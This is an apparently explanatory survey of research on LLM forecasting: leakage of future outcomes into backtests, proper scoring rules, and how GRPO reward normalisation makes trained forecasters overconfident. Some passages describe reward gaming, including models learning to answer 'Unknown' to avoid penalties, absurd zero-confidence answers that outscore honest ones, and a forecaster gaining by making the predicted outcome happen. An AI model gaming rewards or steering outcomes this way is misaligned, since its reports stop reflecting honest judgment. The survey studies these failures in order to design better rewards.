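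A model's release date is a safer limit, because a fixed model can't have been trained on anything later. Chandak and colleagues used it because the Qwen3 models they trained have no official cutoff, and prompting the models for one produced inconsistent dates, most often October 2023 or June 2024. They tested on events after the models' release in April 2025. But their training questions came from before the release, so the models may already have been trained on some of the answers. *AlphaBet* used only events after the July 2025 release of its starting model, GLM-4.5-Air, for training as well as testing. Its mathematical argument that the rewards favour good forecasts also assumes that no outcomes leak.

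The release-date rule excludes the newest models from tests on existing questions. Most of the models Wang and colleagues tested came out after the forecast date of 1 July 2026. They relied instead on the models' training cutoffs, which were before that date, and noted that the best model's Brier score without search was about 0.20. That score is too poor for the models to have memorised many of the answers, but they may have partly remembered a few.

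### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A much simpler approach would be to tell a model to forget everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on facts, word meanings and counterfactual reasoning, and reported both potential and limitations. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on forecasting.

Nine models answered about 470 questions. Some had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest had resolved after all the cutoffs. The models did better on the earlier questions. Instructing them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 percent of this gap, whereas a fully effective instruction should have closed all of it. The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models remember heavily reported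 events better.

Reading a model's reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Models trained specifically to reason had the largest remaining gaps, even though 98.8 percent of their explanations contained no explicit reference to later events. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also relies on a model's explanation. It breaks the explanation into separate claims, dates each one, and has the model try again using only the claims that pass. This is stricter than telling the model to forget, but the model that combines the approved claims may still have memorized the outcome.

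The 52 percent figure probably overstates the leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out that a model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so that none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 relative to the crowd. The gaps that remained in Li and colleagues' study were not much larger, between 0.064 and 0.097.

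Li and colleagues have better evidence than the overall gap. Human forecasters found the two sets of questions almost equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. The stronger evidence is that each model's score worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 around September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 around January 2025. Background knowledge should go out of date gradually, so a sudden change looks more like the models were remembering outcomes. The instruction does fail, but it is hard to say by how much.

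### Measuring what memory adds to a score

Zhang and Stadie prove that a model's forecasts and the outcomes are not enough to determine how much leakage has improved its score. The same numbers could come from a model that forecasts recent events well with little recall of the answers, or from a poor forecaster that has memorized some of them.

They also show why a faint memory is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that an honest forecast would be h, the outcome is y (0 or 1), and the model's memory moves its forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

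p = (1 − w)h + wy

The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². The improvement due to leakage is

w(2 − w)(h − y)²

For example, suppose a model without leaked information would give an event a 40 percent chance, and the event happens. That forecast scores 0.36. If the model half remembers the outcome and says 70 percent instead, it scores 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement it would get from remembering perfectly. Under the same formula, leaks matter most when the outcome is surprising. If the model would have said 95 percent without the leak, remembering the outcome could improve its score by at most 0.0025.

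To test these ideas, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Both copies saw the same text, except that the outcomes were removed from one copy's documents. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 such documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the score improved by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth, where the formula had predicted a larger improvement.

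They then looked for sudden drops in accuracy at the cutoffs of released models, using other models for comparison. On forecasting questions, they found one for GPT-5.5, whose advantage over live forecasts by two related models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Its earlier scores may be inflated by less than that, because in the experiment with planted leaks, the same test gave 0.052 when the true average effect was 0.024. They found no significant drop on forecasting questions for the other models they checked, but the test could have missed leaks with effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. On programming problems with known release dates, the same kind of test found drops for two older models. The share of problems solved, relative to other models, fell by 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their cutoffs.

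### Training in the wrong order

Training can itself leak the future when a model sees questions out of chronological order. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model that trains first on who won an election and then on who won the primaries. The first answer reveals one of the nominees, so the model can earn a good reward on the second question without assessing the primary race. The paper doesn't measure this effect, so it is unclear how much it matters in practice.

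Putting the questions in date order prevents this leak, but a model that has just trained on January's outcomes and moves on to February's only practices forecasting a month ahead, rather than several years ahead.

Replayable environments have a related problem. In Forecast-Dojo, the same event appears on several dates with the same answer, so a model that learns the answer on one date might remember it on another. Ye and colleagues at least prevent this from affecting the test by requiring training events to start and finish before March 2026 and test events to start and finish between March and June. They discard any event that spans the boundary. A training event can still be related to a test event, such as a vote in February and a court challenge to it in April, but by April the result of the vote is legitimate background knowledge.

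### Models trained only on older text

All of these tests depend on recent questions. FutureSearch explains that this works for questions that resolve within months, because their outcomes are newer than the models' training data. A ten-year question with a known outcome is at least ten years old, and any current model will have been trained on accounts of what happened.

One way to avoid leakage is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date, since an existing model already contains later knowledge. This raises the same problems as building a news archive, on a larger scale. Web pages may contain later edits, and a new introduction to an old book may describe what happened afterwards. Storing old versions helps. For their archive, Wang and colleagues used the last revision of each Wikipedia article from before the forecast date. The later stages of training need the same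 care, because modern examples of how to answer questions can contain modern knowledge.

One way to check such a model for knowledge it shouldn't have is to ask it directly about later events. GPT-4o's answer about Biden and Xi suggests that the questioner should also try giving hints or claiming a later cutoff. A more sensitive check is to ask about events on either side of the date and look for a sudden drop in accuracy, as Zhang and Stadie did. A clean model should show no such drop at that date. But if text from several years later has got in, the drop may come at a different date or be too gradual to see. To find out how small a leak the check can catch, the builder can train a second copy with some outcomes added on purpose.

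Even a model with no leaked knowledge of the future can't show whether a current model's scores are inflated. Zhang and Stadie note that its training cutoff would have to come before every test question, which would leave it too out of date to represent the current model.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Live questions | Weeks or months of waiting, and different questions each time | No outcomes |
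| Pages collected while the question is open | Planning ahead, and a new collection for newer models | Hints from modern search rankings |
| Frozen news archive | Sources the crawler missed | Articles with wrong dates, and hints from modern search tools |
| Filtered live web | A check on every page, and the loss of some harmless ones | Leaks the filter misses, and hints from search rankings |
| Time buffer | The most recent news | Outcomes that the question's source reported late |
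| Questions from after the model's release | Far fewer questions, especially for new models | Facts added later to the model's instructions |
| Telling the model to forget | Almost nothing | Much of what it remembers, especially about politics |

The first four protections only control what the model can look up, so a backtest also needs a release-date limit to control what the model can remember. For training, a frozen archive with a release-date limit is probably the best compromise, because a model may attempt each question many times and filtering live pages on every attempt would be expensive. A small set of live questions can then be used to check whether the improvement is real.

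### Auditing a backtest

A researcher who wants to know whether to trust a backtest could check it as follows:

1. List four dates for each question: the forecast date, the date of the latest evidence, the date when the outcome first became public, and the model's release date. Remove questions where the outcome came before either the evidence or the release.
2. Remove questions that could only have resolved one way by the time of the test.
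3. Train a simple classifier on the wording of the questions alone, then test it on questions it hasn't seen. If it does much better than the base rate, the wording is probably leaking answers.
4. Run the model without search. A very good score suggests that it remembers outcomes, but an ordinary score doesn't rule this out.
5. Save every page that the model reads, and have a person check a sample. Start with the questions where the model was confident and right while the crowd was wrong, since leaks improve scores most when the outcome is surprising.
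6. Compare scores just before and just after the model's cutoff with those of a model whose cutoff is elsewhere. Report the smallest leak that the comparison could have detected.
7. Repeat the test on live questions. If the improvement disappears, look for a leak that the other checks missed.

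## How does a scoring rule reward an honest probability?

Once researchers have a set of resolved questions with no leaked answers, they need a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into a grade. Some reasonable-looking formulas reward forecasters for exaggerating, and a model trained on one of them will learn to exaggerate.

Strictly proper scoring rules avoid this problem. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if the forecaster can't expect a better score from reporting anything other than p, and strictly proper if the forecaster can expect a worse score from every other report.

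The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. A forecaster who reports r expects a penalty of (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, which comes to

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, the expected squared-error penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when r = p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0.

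Absolute error, which is the same gap without the squaring, rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 and reports r, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls until r reaches 1. It is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a false claim of certainty. A forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting every probability above 50 percent as 100 percent and every probability below 50 percent as zero. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no event, that score is 1 minus the absolute error.

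Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster's favoured outcome happened, is proper but not strictly proper. An honest report gets the best expected score, but other reports can match it. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely gets the same score for reporting 51, 70 or 99 percent.

Over many questions, a language model gets the best Brier score by reporting probabilities that match how often such events happen, given the evidence it had. This holds whether or not the model has beliefs in the way that a person does.

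### Where mistakes cost most

Strictly proper rules all agree on the best report, but they disagree about how bad the other reports are. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compares the Brier score with three other kinds. If s is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, the first two are:

- Log score: ln s
- Spherical score: s / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The third kind, the beta family, is easiest to understand through decisions. Suppose an embassy will evacuate if the probability of an attack is above some threshold q. If it stays and the attack comes, it loses 1 − q. If it leaves and nothing happens, it loses q. With those losses, evacuating is the better choice exactly when the true probability is above q. A beta score adds up the losses over every possible threshold, giving each one a weight w(q). For a report of r, the penalty is

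∫ (1 − q)w(q) dq, from r to 1, if the event happens
∫ q w(q) dq, from 0 to r, if it doesn't

where w(q) is proportional to q^(α−1)(1 − q)^(β−1), and α and β set where the weight falls. An honest probability leads to the right decision at every threshold, so it also minimises the expected total.

Gneiting and Raftery credit Schervish with showing in 1989 that proper rules for yes-or-no events can generally be written this way, each with its own weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold q by 1/(q(1 − q)), which is largest near 0 and 1. The spherical score gives a threshold of 50 percent nearly three times the weight of one near either end. Weights that follow a Beta(2,8) distribution are concentrated on low thresholds and peak at 12.5 percent, while Beta(8,8) weights are concentrated around 50 percent.

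The weights matter most when a forecaster has nearly ruled out something that then happens. The table shows how far each score falls short of a perfect forecast's score:

| Rule | Said 50% | Said 10% | Said 1% | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Log | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | No limit |
| Spherical | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
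| Beta(8,8) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rules use different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Forecasting 1 percent instead of 10 percent for an event that happens doubles the log penalty, raises the Brier penalty by about a fifth, and barely changes the Beta(8,8) penalty. Under Beta(2,8), the worst penalty for a false alarm is 0.20, a quarter of the worst penalty for missing an event.

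The rules also differ in curvature, which determines how quickly the expected penalty grows as a report moves away from the true probability. Suppose one forecaster reports 46 percent when the true probability is 50, and another reports 1 percent when it is 5. Both are off by four percentage points, and under the Brier score each error adds 0.0016 to the expected penalty. Under the log score, the second error adds about 13 times as much as the first. That seems right for forecasts of rare disasters, where confusing a 1-in-20 risk with a 1-in-100 risk could do serious harm, but less so for forecasts of which of two evenly matched parties will win an election.

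Because the log penalty has no limit, one event that a forecaster called impossible can outweigh any number of good forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* limits the penalty by raising forecasts below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowering those above 0.999 to 0.999, so the worst log score is about −6.9. As a result, forecasts of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 receive the same score. *AlphaBet* notes that a floor on probabilities means the log score is no longer exactly proper. On a question with several possible outcomes, for example, a forecaster could give zero to an unlikely one, add its probability to the others, and still receive the floor's score if the unlikely outcome happened.

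For questions with several outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for every outcome, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Scoring a yes-or-no question this way doubles its usual score. A Brier score of 0.5 can therefore be poor or respectable, depending on which version the researchers used.

### One curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and a single theorem describes them all. If the Brier score's sign is reversed so that higher is better, an honest forecaster that believes an event has probability p has an expected score of −p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this score is lowest at 50 percent and highest at 0 and 100. The curve is convex, which means that a line segment joining any two points on it never passes below it.

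The straight line that just touches the curve at 0.9 has a height of −0.25 at 0.7, which is the expected score of someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9. The expected score of any other dishonest report can be found the same way, using the line that touches the curve at the reported probability. A convex curve never dips below these lines, so no dishonest report has a higher expected score than the honest one.

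Every proper rule, apart from some technical exceptions, comes from a convex curve in this way, and any such curve that is bounded and bends everywhere gives a strictly proper rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this theorem from McCarthy's 1956 version for a finite list of outcomes to the complete characterisation that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007. Leonard Savage published his version in 1971 as part of his work on the foundations of subjective probability.

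The bowl shape also means that proper rules reward research. Suppose a forecaster at 50 percent reads a report that will move its forecast to either 20 or 80 percent, with equal chances. Its expected Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.16 whichever way the forecast moves.

### What a score is made of

An average Brier score doesn't reveal why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

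Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here is the average squared gap between the probabilities the forecaster gave and how often those events happened, so it measures poor calibration, and lower is better. Resolution, a form of discrimination, measures how far the event frequencies in the forecaster's groups of forecasts are from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and equals b(1 − b) if a share b of them resolve yes.

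Suppose a forecaster says 90 percent on 50 questions, of which 35 resolve yes, and 10 percent on another 50, of which 5 resolve yes. The share resolving yes is 70 percent in the first group, 10 percent in the second, and 40 percent overall.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | ½ × (0.9 − 0.7)² + ½ × (0.1 − 0.1)² | 0.02 |
| Resolution | ½ × (0.7 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.1 − 0.4)² | 0.09 |
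| Uncertainty | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.24 | 0.17 |

The forecaster could remove the 0.02 by saying 70% instead of 90%, without learning anything new. Improving resolution is harder, because the forecaster has to work out which of those 50 events were more likely than the others.

Scores on different question sets aren't comparable because their uncertainty terms differ. Weather forecasters tried to solve this with skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over some reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper, even if the underlying rule is proper. On a single question with a reference forecast of 10 percent, the skill score divides the forecaster's Brier penalty by 0.81 if the event happens and by 0.01 if it doesn't, so errors in the second case count 81 times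 as much. A forecaster who believes 70 percent gets the best expected score by reporting about 3 percent. Murphy showed that the benefit of this hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so skill scores are fairly safe for summarising a long test but would be a bad reward for one question.

Murphy's split also doesn't separate consistent bias from random error, a distinction that matters for training. For example, one forecaster might always say 90 percent for events that each have a 70 percent chance, while another says 50 percent half the time and 90 percent half the time, at random. Both have a reliability term of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.25, even though the second is right on average. Averaging many of the second forecaster's forecasts would lower the score to 0.21, but averaging wouldn't improve the first forecaster's score.

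Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate these cases in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the variation that doesn't. They applied the model to the IARPA tournaments and found that noise reduction played a surprising role in making forecasters more accurate. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

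Murphy's three parts are calculated exactly from the forecasts and outcomes. Bias, information and noise are estimates that assume the forecasts come from hidden quantities with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the improvements implied by this statistical model differed from the observed ones by roughly one to two percent of the untrained language model's score.

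*AlphaBet* divides the shortfall differently for a model that does its own research. The information gap is what the model loses by missing evidence in the archive, and the reporting gap is what it loses by misjudging the evidence it found. Suppose the model never opened an article that would have moved an ideal forecaster to either 90 or 50 percent, with equal chances. Without the article, the best forecast is 70 percent. If the model says 80, its information gap is 0.04 and its reporting gap is 0.01. In practice, nobody knows the ideal probabilities, so researchers can't read either gap directly from a score.

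### Scoring an answer in words

An open-ended question, such as who will be Ukraine's next prime minister, has no fixed list of outcomes to spread probability over. Chandak and colleagues ask the model for one answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. They start from the Brier score for several outcomes, assume that the model gives every other answer a probability of zero, and shift the scale so that zero confidence earns zero. The reward is then

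1 − (1 − q)², if the answer is right
−q², if it is wrong

They admit that the assumption isn't strictly correct. A model might give one candidate a 40 percent chance and another a 35 percent chance, but it gets no credit for the second.

If the answer has a true chance c of being right, the expected reward is

2qc − q² = c² − (q − c)²

This peaks at q = c, where it equals c², so the model does best by stating its honest confidence. Since c² rises with c, the model also does best by giving the most likely answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same reward differently, by adding one point for a correct answer to the negative Brier score of the stated confidence. They proved that this reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

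Without the extra point for correctness, a model could get a perfect Brier score by naming somebody who will certainly not be prime minister and stating zero confidence. Adding the point solves this for the Brier score but not for the log score, because the log penalty has no limit. Suppose the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the log score of the confidence. An absurd answer with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest answer with a 10 percent chance of being right earns −0.23 on average. The absurd answer scores higher on average unless the model has an answer with at least a 65 percent chance of being right. A bigger bonus for correctness lowers that threshold, but Damani and colleagues show that no finite bonus removes the problem entirely.

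Even the Brier version gives a model little reward for attempting hard questions. If its best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, the expected reward is only 0.01, compared with 0 for not trying. Going from an 80 to a 90 percent chance on an easier question adds 0.17. Yet a 10 percent chance of naming a surprise winner months ahead may reflect much better judgment than a 90 percent chance of naming the favourite. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on the Brier reward alone often stopped guessing.

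### What the guarantee requires

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probability, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that the resolver records outcomes correctly. If it makes errors, forecasters can expect a better score by reporting less confidence than they have.

The forecaster must also be trying to get the best expected score. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for any forecast with a Brier score below 0.05. An employee who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can't win the bonus by reporting 70 percent, which scores 0.09 at best, but has a 70 percent chance of winning it by reporting 80 percent. Rescaling scores during training can also distort the incentive.

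The proof treats p as fixed, so it applies only when the forecaster cannot influence the event. The bowl-shaped curve is highest at its ends, so a forecaster with some influence gains by making the outcome more certain. Someone who believes a ceasefire is 70 percent likely has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, but could cut it to zero by forecasting a 0 percent chance and then making sure the talks fail.

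Finally, the reward has to depend on the score itself, not on rank. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and whoever scores better on that one question wins a prize. If the first honestly reports 70 percent, the second can report 71 percent and win whenever the event happens. This adds only 0.0001 to the second forecaster's expected Brier penalty, but it turns a certain tie into a 70 percent chance of winning.

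## What happens when a scoring rule becomes a reinforcement-learning reward?

The usual way to train a forecaster on outcomes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several of a model's answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. Each answer, together with the reasoning that leads to it, is called a rollout.

Rewarding only the highest-scoring forecast would encourage exaggeration, but comparing each score with the average doesn't have to, because the size of each score still counts. Whether the model still does best by forecasting honestly depends on how the training program makes the comparison.

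### One training step

One of the sample questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* asks whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire agreement before 1 March 2026. The model has to answer as of 3 December 2025, using summaries of ten news articles. In them, Donald Trump calls a deal "very close" while Russia rules out major concessions. A training step on a question like this has four parts:

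1. The model produces eight rollouts, each ending in a probability.
2. A scoring rule grades each probability against the recorded outcome.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The difference is that rollout's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages become less likely. Larger advantages have larger effects.

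Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 percent, and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Eight made-up forecasts would get these advantages:

| Forecast | If there is no agreement | If there is an agreement | Average over many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.088 | −0.312 | +0.008 |
| 10% | +0.081 | −0.219 | +0.021 |
| 15% | +0.068 | −0.132 | +0.028 |
| 20% (two rollouts) | +0.051 | −0.049 | +0.031 |
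| 30% | +0.001 | +0.101 | +0.021 |
| 40% | −0.069 | +0.231 | −0.009 |
| 60% | −0.269 | +0.431 | −0.129 |

If the two countries sign an agreement, the training step makes the two correct forecasts less likely and strongly reinforces the worst one. It also reinforces the reasoning behind that forecast, which may have been to take Trump at his word. If they don't sign, the forecast of 5 percent gets the biggest reward, and it is also wrong.

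The last column shows why training can work anyway. If 20 percent of such events happen, the 20 percent forecast has the highest average advantage. That average must be over different questions with similarly strong evidence, because a resolved question has the same outcome every time. Repeating one question would mostly teach the model the answer to that question. Training in the study ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 32. If that means 32 questions per step, training used 6,400 questions, fewer than the 7,076 in the training set, so each one probably appeared no more than once.

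The right forecast scores reliably better than a nearby wrong one only over many questions. When an event's true probability is 20 percent, a forecast of 20 percent has a better Brier score than a forecast of 30 percent by 0.05 if the event doesn't happen, and a worse one by 0.15 if it does. Its average lead is 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 250 such questions.

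Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't distort any of this. Brier rewards are never above zero, so without the subtraction every rollout would become less likely, by an amount that depends mainly on how surprising the outcome was. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that subtracting the average multiplies the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, it shrinks by an eighth, and the best forecast stays the same. But if all eight rollouts give the same probability, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

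*AlphaBet* has its model forecast each event on several dates and compares only rollouts from the same date, because a forecast made the day before a deadline would easily beat one made a month earlier. A rollout that gives no readable probability has to score at least as badly as the worst valid forecast, or the model could avoid a bad score by not answering.

### How dividing by the standard deviation breaks the incentive

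The original version of GRPO, which its designers used for mathematics, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A maths problem has a fixed right answer, so the division only changes how much each problem counts, but on a forecasting question the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

For the eight forecasts above, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.11 if there is no agreement and 0.23 if there is one. Dividing by these standard deviations roughly halves the weight of an agreement relative to no agreement. The model then learns as if the chance of an agreement were about 11 percent instead of 20 percent, so the 10 percent forecast has the highest average advantage.

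The distortion gets worse as training goes on. Suppose an event has a true probability p of 0.6, and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around r = 0.6 with a small standard deviation s. If the event happens, the reward is −(1 − r)², so the rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − r)s, or 0.8s. If it doesn't happen, the reward is −r² and the standard deviation is about 2rs, or 1.2s. Dividing each outcome's probability by its standard deviation gives the outcomes new weights:

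Event happens: 0.6 / 0.8s = 0.75/s
Event doesn't happen: 0.4 / 1.2s = 0.33/s

The first weight is 69 percent of the total, so the forecast with the best average reward is now 0.69. In general, the odds of this new target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast:

target odds = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r)

Once the model's forecasts cluster around 0.69, the target moves to 0.77, then to 0.84, then 0.88, and it keeps drifting towards 1. For an event with a true probability below 50 percent, the target drifts towards 0. At exactly 50 percent, the true odds are 1, so the target equals the model's current forecast, and a model that forecasts 80 percent gets no correction.

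This formula leaves out the tiny constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant much larger than the spread of rewards would remove the distortion, but *AlphaBet* used one millionth when it tested the division.

Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't help. Any smooth strictly proper rule gives each decision threshold q some weight w(q). Its reward changes at a rate of (1 − r)w(r) if the event happens and rw(r) if it doesn't, so w(r) cancels out and the same formula applies. Bereket and Leskovec analysed the log and Brier scores and suspected that other strictly proper rules would have the same problem, which the algebra supports when forecasts are tightly clustered.

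They also showed the drift in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own hidden chance of a yes. A very simple model picked a probability from 1 to 99 percent for each category, with the log score as its reward. When trained with the division, it ended up giving 99 percent for every category whose true chance was above 50 percent and 1 percent for every category below. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies after sorting the forecasts into ten bins, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

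The second test used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and real biology experiments. The model had to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. Its calibration error was 0.292 when training included division by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Two other training methods that omit this division also produced well-calibrated models.

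In both tests, the division hardly affected how often the model was on the right side of 50 percent, so a researcher tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. The reward on held-out questions began falling early in the biology run, so tracking it would probably have revealed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec deliberately kept training to see where the model would end up, and stopping at the best point would have produced a less overconfident model.

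The remedy is to leave out the division, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, *AlphaBet*, and Chandak and colleagues all do. The first paper also drops a common penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the penalty trades off forecast quality against staying close to that model. A small penalty may not matter much, since Bereket and Leskovec kept one in the biology test and the models trained without the division were still well calibrated.

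*AlphaBet* extends the theory to questions with several outcomes and proves that the division changes the target unless the rewards have the same standard deviation under every outcome. Depending on those standard deviations, the division can make the forecast overconfident, flatten it, or shift probability from one outcome to another. The proof assumes very large groups in which the model reads the same evidence in every rollout. A model that does its own searches reads different evidence in different rollouts, so the paper also tests the effect directly.

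It trained GLM-4.5-Air four times, with the Brier or log score as the reward, and with or without the division. After 39 training steps, the models had these average Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Reward | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 on the same benchmark, so training with the division was apparently worse than no training. The damage was mostly to calibration, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

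The gap in the first row comes partly from unusable answers, which got the worst possible score. The model trained on the Brier reward with the division gave 121 of them out of 3,188 answers, compared with 3 for its counterpart. Leaving them out cuts the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. Both models in the log pair gave similarly few unusable answers, so their gap of 0.092 is more reliable evidence.

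### Does it matter which proper rule is the reward?

With unlimited data and a perfect training method, every strictly proper rule should lead to the same honest forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* tested what happens with limited training. It trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, separately on each of five rules using the same 7,076 questions, then tested each version on 965 others. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and had deadlines 7 to 90 days away.

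The last three columns estimate how much of the untrained model's Brier score each version removed by reducing bias, adding information and reducing noise. A negative number means the version got worse in that respect.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
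| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |
| Untrained model | 0.1861 | 0.110 | – | – | – |

All five rules improved the Brier score, and for each one, reducing bias contributed at least as much as adding information. Only 28.5 percent of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Much of what they learned was probably that the events in such questions usually don't happen. That is useful, but the gains in the information column are better evidence of improved judgment, and they were small.

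The model trained with Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because that rule gives most weight to errors around 50 percent, while most of these events were unlikely. Its longer reasoning didn't make up for this, though it wrote about seven times as much per answer as the model trained with the spherical rule.

The other four Brier scores are too close to rank. The main comparison has only one training run per rule, and another run with a different random seed could easily change the order. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier conditions with three seeds each, the log models' scores ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670 and the Brier models' from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The log reward did slightly better on average, reversing the order in the table. The researchers also used the same training settings for every rule, though some rules might have done better with different settings.

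The difference in the type of error was more consistent. Across the three seeds, the Brier models used more information, while the log models had less bias and noise. This could matter in practice, because averaging can remove noise but can't add information. Taking the median of five forecasts from each model in the main comparison improved the Brier model's score to 0.1610 and the log model's to 0.1627. An organisation that can generate several forecasts per question might therefore prefer the Brier reward, and one that acts on a single forecast might prefer the log reward. This conclusion is tentative, because the evidence comes from one model and one set of questions.

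### Rewarding the answer as well as the confidence

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards for open-ended questions: accuracy alone, their Brier reward for an answer and its stated confidence, and the sum of the two.

A reward for accuracy alone ignores the model's stated confidence, and calibration got worse. Damani and colleagues had found an extreme case with questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. A model trained only on correctness answered 63 percent of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed to be certain every time.

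Their alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the same Brier reward as Chandak and colleagues, which includes one point for a correct answer. It lowered the calibration error to 0.03 and barely changed accuracy, which was 62 percent.

On forecasting questions, however, the Brier reward led the model to answer "Unknown" in about 40 percent of samples. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns a reward of zero. A guess with probability c of being right and stated confidence q has an expected reward of c² − (q − c)², which is positive only if q is less than 2c. For example, if c is 10 percent and the model states 30 percent, the expected reward is −0.03. A model this overconfident gets a better reward for answering "Unknown" than for guessing, and it may learn to do that before it learns to state lower confidence. Damani and colleagues' model was right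 much more often, which probably explains why the same reward didn't hurt its accuracy.

Adding the accuracy reward gives the model a second point for a right answer. The full reward is then

2 − (1 − q)², if the answer is right
−q², if it is wrong

and its expected value is

c + c² − (q − c)²

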